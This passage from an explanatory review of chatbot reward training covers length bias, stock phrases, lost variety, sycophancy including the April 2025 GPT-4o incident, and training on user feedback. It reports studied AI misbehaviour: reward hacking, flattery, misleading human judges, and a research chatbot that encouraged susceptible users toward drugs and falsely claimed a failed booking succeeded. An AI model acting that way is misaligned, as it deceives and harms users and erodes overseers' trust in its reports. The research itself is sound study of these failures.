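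| Task | Longer reply preferred in the data | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens, before and after | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| Dialogue | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

People who compared answers to general questions chose the longer one only slightly more often than chance. But the preference model's scores followed length closely, and training more than doubled the length of the answers while improving almost nothing else that the model measured.

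The correlation alone doesn't show that the model overrated length. A model that had learned only the raters' slight preference for longer answers would produce scores that tracked length perfectly, because nothing else would make them differ. But this model had learned little else, and policy gradient training reinforces whatever separates high scores from low ones. Length was an easy pattern to learn from noisy data. Singhal and colleagues found that the preference models had low confidence about most pairs throughout their training, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer reply.

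The score also seems to exaggerate how much the answers improved. On general questions, it rose by 0.7 to 0.8 during training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this predicts that people would pick the new answers about 68% of the time, but the language models that stood in for raters picked them 58% of the time. So raters do seem to like somewhat longer answers, and the preference model wrongly extended that preference to answers much longer than most of those it had learned from.

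Correcting for length has had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues discarded some comparisons so that longer replies no longer won more often. On technical questions, this cut answers to 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and judges preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. On general questions, the preference model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing, which suggests that it had relied mostly on length. In dialogue, its scores still followed length almost as closely as before. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on both technical and general questions. In dialogue, the penalty shortened replies from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred them to the standard ones only 44% of the time. The judges may themselves favour long answers, so these percentages may understate the quality of the shorter replies.

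*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length in direct preference training changed the balance between quality and distance from the starting model, but didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on length. Excessive length is still a problem with newer models. In Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run, the reviewing model penalised it three times in the first 45 steps, for stories that ran past 2,000 words with repeated confrontations and several epilogues.

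### Questions and stock phrases

Questions came back even though no term in a preference model rewards them. The reviewing model listed stacked questions as an exploit in all three counselling runs: the one with single replies, the one with whole conversations and the one with the corrected preference model. In the original run, it listed them by step 37. Menus of options also appeared in all three runs.

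See and colleagues found in 2019 that raters enjoyed a chatbot most when about two thirds of its turns contained a question. Psychologists presumably also prefer a counsellor who asks something to one who only comments. If so, the preference for a question is real, and the model's mistake is to score a reply with three questions even higher. The hand-written formulas of 2019 contained the same mistake, but here the model learned it from examples.

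Stock phrases are harder to classify. Besides "Okay" in the counselling replies, the policy used the word "galactic" in almost every story by the end of training, whatever the prompt. Stock phrases also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the preference model never scores. The share of reasoning passages naming the Reddit forum where the story prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

A reader comparing two stories may prefer the one set in space, and a psychologist may find "Okay" a friendly way to begin a reply. Neither would want it every time, but a choice between two replies can't show that, because repetition appears only across many replies. The preference model could therefore score each reply correctly and still train a policy that nobody would want to talk to for long. Researchers can check whether raters prefer longer replies by counting how often they chose the longer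 one. The same count for "Okay" and "galactic" would show whether raters liked these words or the model rewarded the words when raters liked something else.

### Less variety

RLHF can reduce variety throughout a model's replies, not only in how they open. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared a model trained to imitate human summaries with the same model after RLHF. Each wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, although they contradicted one another about as often as before. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, as the model moved towards a single style.

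Choosing summaries by the same preference score didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so the score alone can't explain why RLHF's summaries share a style. Reinforcement learning must have contributed. Despite the loss of variety, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the imitation model's, including on news articles, which neither model had trained on. For general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

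Training would reduce variety somewhat even if the score were perfect, because it amplifies mild preferences. A stronger KL penalty should counteract this by keeping the policy closer to the more varied model it started from. But when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, both quality and variety fell, which the theory doesn't predict.

Newer work attributes the loss of variety to more causes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the model's variety before any of these stages.

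| Version | Imitating examples | Direct preference training | Rewards for checkable answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety while learning to imitate only two other models, which left little for preference training to remove. The other version imitated more varied sources and lost much more variety in the preference stage. Neither version used a separate preference model, so these figures can't show how much variety RLHF would have removed, but they do show that imitation can narrow a model as severely as preference training can.

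Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, since a model that gives 16 different answers to a sum gets at least 15 of them wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. In tasks with exact instructions to follow, 83% of the loss remained, while in short programming problems only 38% did. In story writing, which has no correct answer, training reduced 16 attempts at the same prompt from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories to 2.6. A language model judged the trained versions' stories better than the original model's more than 97% of the time. The wording became more varied even as the stories became more alike, so counting repeated phrases would have missed the change.

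Developers can also reward variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports replies that vary more in wording and meaning than those from standard RLHF, and that GPT-4 rated higher. If that holds more widely, some of the loss of variety is a flaw in current methods and isn't necessary for better replies.

### Several preference models at once

Another defence is an *ensemble*, a group of preference models whose scores developers combine, usually by taking the average or the lowest. Developers hope that if one model scores a reply too highly, the others won't. In this invented example, three models score three replies to the same message.

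| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.9 |
| A poor answer with a phrase that Model 1 overrates | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.3 |
| The good answer padded to twice its length | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.5 |

Averaging the three models' scores still ranks the overrated phrase above the good answer, because Model 1's error is so large. Using the lowest score ranks the phrase last. But the padded answer ranks first under both methods, because all three models overrate length.

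Averaging several models' scores reduces their independent errors. If quality and error vary equally, half of a rise in one model's score reflects better quality, compared with 80% for the average of four models whose errors are unrelated. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the models share, and these are the more likely cause when quality falls rather than improving more slowly. Models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues took the lowest of several estimates from one network, which helped little on its own.

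Aouad and colleagues count ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, citing Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues. The title of the Eisenstein paper says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues also think it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to avoid exploits using only preference models, even when several are combined. Models with different pretraining and different raters should share fewer errors, though they cost more to build. Even these models would have trouble with the "Okay" opening, because raters who compare single replies don't experience reading it ten times.

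## When raters approve of worse answers

Some bad habits, such as the counselling bot's stacked questions, arise because the preference model wrongly predicts which answers raters prefer. A more accurate model could correct those habits, but it wouldn't help when raters prefer the worse answer, because it would reward that answer too.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with it to one that corrects it. A preference model that predicts the raters' choices perfectly scores the agreeing reply 0.2 higher. If the starting model agrees half the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the ideal policy agrees 88% of the time.

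*Sycophancy* means telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The usual explanation is that raters can see agreement, confidence and warmth in a reply, but often can't tell whether it is true without taking time to check. Some raters will therefore choose a reply that sounds right over a correct one. The preference model learns from those choices, and training then makes the chatbot more agreeable. This explanation could be wrong at any step. Raters might check well enough, they might not care much for agreement, or training might strengthen something else.

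### What a rater can check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward training makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge whether the output was correct, with a bonus for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes per question, and programmers had ten minutes per program. Across 250 questions per task, they judged output from before and after training without knowing which version they were seeing.

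Training raised approval but hardly changed how often the output was correct. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong output approved, before | Wrong output approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model of judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
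| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report flaws in the code behind this seemingly strong evidence. The code cut the stories so short that in more than 85% of cases the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models never saw the stories, so they couldn't recognise the right answer either. Under those conditions, the model could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original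 setup, the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of the questions.

They then used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and showed the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they hid most of the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They reran only the version with Chatbot Arena votes and didn't repeat the human judgments. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problems cut off.

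Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. But the two experiments support the first step of the explanation. Judges rewarded persuasive arguments when they lacked the evidence and correct answers when they had it. Human raters fall between these two cases, depending on the question and how much time they have.

### How much raters like agreement

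In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied data that Anthropic had used to train preference models, to see whether raters favored replies that agreed with the user. They had GPT-4 label how the two replies in each of 15,000 comparisons differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model predicted the raters' choices from those labels with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

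With the other features held equal, raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so their preference for agreement is a problem only when a truthful reply would contradict the user.

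Sharma and colleagues therefore tested 266 common misconceptions, where the two conflict. For each one, they compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user against a correction without an explanation and a correction that explained the mistake. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the unexplained correction 95% of the time, though much of this may be because the model scores detailed replies higher. The agreeing reply usually scored below the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

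Paid workers also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so wounded pride can't explain their errors. The falsehoods they saw were unusually convincing, because the researchers had generated 4,096 replies agreeing with each misconception and kept the one that another preference model scored highest.

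Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the cases by having a language model judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The model also judged how far each reply agreed with the claim. It matched human judges on about 92% of test items. The table shows how many percentage points more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

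| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference as weak, and in many pairs the two replies were equally agreeable. But when the replies differed, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. That is higher than the 55% in the example above, where training could produce agreement nearly nine times out of ten. Sharma and colleagues tried to hold other qualities equal, but these raw figures don't, so agreement itself may explain only part of the preference.

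Chatbot Arena's users often favoured agreement with bad moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters, who came from five countries, slightly disfavoured it. Whether raters favour undeserved agreement therefore depends on who they are, what they read and what the developer asks them to judge.

The results also show how hard it is to distinguish the two faults. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will be right to prefer agreement, but the preference model may learn that agreement is good in general. In that case, the model has generalized wrongly from sound ratings. More comparisons in which the user is mistaken could correct this, but they would make it worse if the raters also approved of the mistaken claims.

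### From choices to behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a preference score increases agreement with a false belief. For the ideal policy, the rise in the share of agreeing replies is

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree. Training multiplies the probability of a reply with score r by a factor of e^(r/β), before rescaling. The average of this factor is m₁ over agreeing replies, m₀ over correcting replies and Z over all replies. Agreement becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀.

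In the earlier example, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, and agreement rises from 50% to 88%. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same ratio would have raised agreement to 7%. Training has less effect in that case because a model that already corrects users confidently rarely produces agreement that training could amplify.

Training can favour correcting the user even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a flattering reply to each of nine ordinary corrections, but only 5% prefer it to a tenth, excellent one. The corrections still have a higher average score than the flattering reply, because the tenth scores so far above it. Training would then favour correcting the user, provided the starting model sometimes writes the excellent correction.

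Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available preference models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

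Shapira and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from people's preferences, not from how those preferences are modelled. Their theory assumes a perfect preference model, but their experiment used real ones, and no raters judged the replies those models scored. Some of the 30–40% could therefore come from preference models that failed to capture their raters' preferences.

Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that sycophancy has more than one cause. When they added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's preference model scored, the model picked less sycophantic replies. It evidently had some ability to recognise truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. Using those ordinary scores to pick the best of up to 32 replies made the chatbot less likely to accept a user's wrong answer, but during reinforcement learning it became more likely to praise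 work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The chatbot was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so preference training wasn't the only cause.

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants in 2023 and found that all were sycophantic to some degree. After a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 newer models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, messages written to invite undeserved agreement, and the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised that rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

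These messages were unusually difficult, and everyday rates can be lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted on Simon Willison's blog in May 2026, found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On both topics, the user's account is often the only evidence, so an outside rater would also have little to check it against.

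### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed chatbot began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

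OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May, described a change in the reward. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

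Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen without any single reward going wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank reply to a poor business plan scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on users' votes, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply gets the higher total once votes make up more than 40% of the weight. OpenAI didn't publish its weights or test results for each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the votes contributed.

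Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

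The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of votes as the new reward. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn more thumbs-ups will also do well in a test that counts them.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let problems of personality or honesty block a release even when A/B results were good, and give more weight to testers' impressions and users' long-term satisfaction. The essay *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* criticised OpenAI for not promising to stop using votes as a reward. It quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and first author on the 2017 ADEM paper, who called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

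### Rewards from users

There is still a good case for learning from users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the people a chatbot serves. Users' reactions come from those people, in real situations and in very large numbers. A user may also know things that a rater can't, such as whether a suggested repair worked. OpenAI also says votes are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

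Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. They first trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of the chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, with the hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and tested each version on at least a million messages from real users.

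| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users did give more hearts, so the learned score predicted some real user behavior. But the 28% increase was only about 280 more hearts per million replies. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

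Both faults appear in this experiment. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes on every turn, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Nobody wanted this, since the goodbyes had coincided with hearts but hadn't caused them. The chatbot also became more cheerful, which users evidently liked, but the heart model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Better predictions of hearts would fix the early goodbyes but wouldn't help users spot errors they had no reason to suspect.

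Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These are also areas where people can easily mistake a warm reply for a good one. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner can tell immediately whether the answer is comforting, but may not learn for months whether it was wise.

One response is to reward a slower signal, such as whether users come back. Han and colleagues found that users whose first day included more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, but this doesn't show that the hearts, or the replies that earned them, brought people back. They also warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies. Rewarding retention may not penalise sycophancy either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies higher and were more willing to return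 to the AI that gave them. Session length has similar problems, and in 2019 people had their longest chats with the chatbot they rated worst.

Users' votes have another weakness, which Shapira and colleagues expect to make sycophancy worse. Users judge replies to their own messages, so someone who holds a false belief gets to judge whether the chatbot should have corrected it. An independent rater might not share the belief. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote this way, the votes show a strong preference for agreement with bad moral claims, which fits this idea. But the preference is much weaker in Anthropic's data, even though those raters also wrote their own messages. Nobody has yet tested the idea directly.

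### Finding the users who approve

A chatbot can also learn which users will approve of a bad answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful wishes, such as returning to drugs. A few users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the others sound advice.

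Training can teach a model to encourage the 2% even though the other 98% disapprove of such replies, because the model can treat the two groups differently. Suppose every approved reply earns 1 and every disapproved one earns −1. Encouraging everyone earns −0.96 on average, and giving everyone sound advice earns 0.96. Encouraging only the 2% and giving everyone else sound advice earns the full 1. Training can find this small improvement as long as something in the conversation reveals which kind of user is present.

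In another setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

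Standard tests missed most of this. The therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

The simulation made the task easier in some respects, because the researchers scripted the users' reactions in the instructions for the models that played them, and described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent. The chatbot still learned to target these users when the researchers removed those descriptions but left other differences between the groups. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic and that they tested no real people. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't show whether this has happened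 in any deployed companion.

Paid raters are less exposed to such targeting because a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With users, their messages and any stored profile provide the information that targeting requires.

### A judge that can be persuaded

The hand-written rewards of 2016 compared vectors or added up word probabilities, so a chatbot could not raise its score through flattery, persuasion or sounding sure. Chatbots exploited these formulas with loops and repeated questions, which people noticed within a few turns. Even when Jaques and colleagues rewarded users' laughter and good mood, which produced cheerful bots, separate human ratings showed that quality had declined. When human approval is itself the reward, those ratings can rise as the answers get worse.

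A model trained with a formula as its reward can still mislead people. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a fixed rule rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because students usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Persuasion couldn't change the reward, but the rule missed the same kinds of errors as the students, so programs written to satisfy it misled them too. Each problem came with about 34 tests, and running all of them caught errors that both the rule and the students had missed.

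## Judging one reply or the whole conversation

In 2016, Li and colleagues tried to reward a chatbot for how its replies affected the rest of the conversation. Their ease-of-answering formula estimated whether a dull reply would come next, and they added up rewards over up to five turns of self-play. Early preference training mostly dropped this aim. Raters usually compared replies to the same message, without considering later turns. In Anthropic's open-ended chats, the reply the rater picked became part of the conversation, but the preference model still learned only which reply had looked better at that moment.

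A rater can guess what will happen next, and the preference model may learn some of that foresight. But the rater never sees the later turns, so nothing corrects a wrong guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this leads raters to favour complete answers that presume too much over clarifying questions.

### A guess against a question

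Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan three days in Rome without saying who is travelling. The chatbot can write a full plan for a typical couple or ask who is coming. The user scores each of the chatbot's next three replies out of 10.

| First reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan that happens to fit | 8 | 9 | 9 | 26 |
| Full plan that doesn't fit | 4 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
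| Clarifying question | 3 | 9 | 9 | 21 |

If the plan doesn't fit, the user mentions a toddler, reads a second plan, and only then thinks to mention a grandmother in a wheelchair. When asked the question, the user mentions both at once.

If the guess fits 30% of the time, the full plan averages 5.2 on the first turn and the question gets 3, so anyone comparing first replies would pick the plan. Over three turns, though, the plan averages 19 and the question 21. If the guess fits with probability *q*, the plan earns 4 + 4*q* on the first turn, which is always more than 3. Its total is 16 + 10*q*, which is more than 21 only if *q* is above one half. A rater would have to know *q* and foresee how both conversations would go to choose well from the first replies alone.

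Zhang and colleagues let the conversation run one exchange further before comparing replies. Their chatbot answered factual questions, many of which had several correct answers depending on what the user meant. When it asked a clarifying question, a simulated user for each meaning replied and received a final answer. The question's score was the share of these users who got the answer they wanted, and ties went to the direct answer so that the chatbot wouldn't ask needlessly. On three language models, this training raised F1, a score that penalises both missing and wrong answers, by 4–5% over training on ordinary comparisons. It is easy to check whether a user got the right short factual answer, but there is no such check for a trip plan or a counselling session.

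### Comparing finished conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) compared whole conversations rather than single replies. They trained a teacher chatbot on lessons with a simulated student, without telling it whether the student learned best from discussion or from hands-on work. A language model read two finished lessons and picked the better one, using written criteria such as clear explanations and room for questions.

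Their main method doesn't convert these choices into Bradley–Terry scores. It values a reply *y*, after the conversation so far *x*, as

Q(x, y) = E[ P(the finished conversation beats another by the same policy) − α × Σ KL ]

E is the average over the ways the conversation might continue, and the sum covers the KL penalties from this turn onward. The opponent improves along with the policy. For problems small enough to list every possible state, Shani and colleagues proved that training reaches a policy that no other policy is preferred to, when the penalties are included. This holds even if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which scores can't represent.

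They compared this method with ordinary RLHF on single replies and with RLHF on a score learned from whole lessons. The figures show how often a language model preferred this method's lessons, for two sizes of chatbot.

| Methods compared | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-lesson score against single-reply score | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| Direct whole-lesson preferences against single-reply score | 72.3% | 95.1% |
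| Direct whole-lesson preferences against whole-lesson score | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The single-reply method was a reasonable baseline, because its instructions asked the judge to consider each reply's effect on the whole lesson. Shani and colleagues also tried continuing the lesson from both replies before comparing them, but this too did worse than whole-lesson training. They suggest that estimates made this way become biased when the policy changes during training.

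The same language model supplied the training preferences and picked the winners in the table, with no people involved. The experiment therefore shows that whole-lesson comparisons are better for training a chatbot to give lessons this model will pick, but not that people would learn more from the chatbot. Human raters would also have to read two whole conversations to make one choice.

### Looking ahead from each reply

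The closest modern relative of the 2016 reward comes partly from the same people. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored a reply by simulating what might follow it, and Michel Galley and Jianfeng Gao are authors of both papers. The reward for a reply *m* is

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R(h, m, f | g) ]

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *g* is the user's goal, and *f* is a continuation in which GPT-4o-mini plays the user. R scores the whole conversation:

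R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a reference, such as a published article or the right answer to a maths problem. The second term penalises long conversations, and λ sets how severely. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues simulated only a few turns ahead and found that two was a good compromise.

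One of their examples closely resembles the trip to Rome. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also removes common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other asks about the user's preferences first. A judge rated the program higher for immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, since the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The look-ahead reward was clearly higher for the question.

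Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this reward and compared it with the untrained model, which they tested with and without instructions to ask questions. In the version shown here, the model kept training on pairs of better and worse replies during the simulations.

| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask questions | Look-ahead training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
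| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Interactivity rose most, but it was also part of the reward. Like the longer simulated conversations of 2016, the increase is therefore weak evidence of better conversations. The gains in solved problems are more convincing, though small.

The trained model also responded with clarifying questions more often on a task it hadn't been trained on. It did so for 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also for 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. It had learned to distinguish the two to some extent, but had also become more likely to respond this way in general.

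In the user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three chatbots over at least eight turns. People who used the look-ahead model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained one. This is much better evidence than the 2016 judgments of self-play transcripts, because people were taking part in the conversations. But none of the three chatbots was trained on immediate rewards. Wu and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation, so some of the increase in satisfaction may come from training on similar tasks rather than from looking ahead.

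### When the simulated user is too helpful

A look-ahead reward depends on the simulator's prediction of what the user will do next. In the Rome example, the question scores 21 only if the user gives a useful answer. Suppose it scores 15 otherwise. If a share *a* of users answer usefully, the question averages 15 + 6*a*, which beats the plan's 19 only when *a* is above two thirds. Training with a simulated user who always answers usefully would therefore teach the chatbot to ask. But if only half of real users did so, the question would average 18, and the plan would be better.

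Simulated users do tend to be this helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer-service program. People were polite in 15.3% of their turns, while GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49.0%. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also gave more of the relevant details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The program solved 63.6% of the problems when people brought them and up to 77.8% when simulators did.

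More capable models haven't removed the gap. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82–84% with three leading models as users. It gives the same 63.6% for people but names a different customer-service model from the one Zhou and colleagues used, so the comparison may not be exact. Simulated users can also be less cooperative than real ones. In *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), 51% of real customers left their contact details with a merchant, while the simulated figure ranged from 6% to 80% depending on the language model playing the customer.

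These differences affect what a chatbot learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Language models scored each whole conversation, and the table shows their scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows results from 283 people who chose between two assistants' replies while writing with them.

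| Partner in training | Score with role-played user | Score with learned simulator | Wins over untrained assistant, with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Language model told to play a user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Simulator trained on real users' messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the score by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. The 2017 negotiation chatbot had failed in a similar way after practising on a partner that gave in too easily. On a separate test of real users' requests, a more capable role-player did not clearly improve results, but a larger learned simulator did.

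Wu and colleagues had also used a role-played user, yet people preferred their chatbot. The two studies differ in the starting model, the reward and how people judged the chatbots, so it isn't clear why only one succeeded. A role-played user can evidently be useful, but a rising score with one is weak evidence of how people will react.

### Simulators with rewards of their own

Simulators that imitate real users sound natural but often wander off the task or stop before explaining it. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a simulator with rewards, and the rewards needed protection against hacking.

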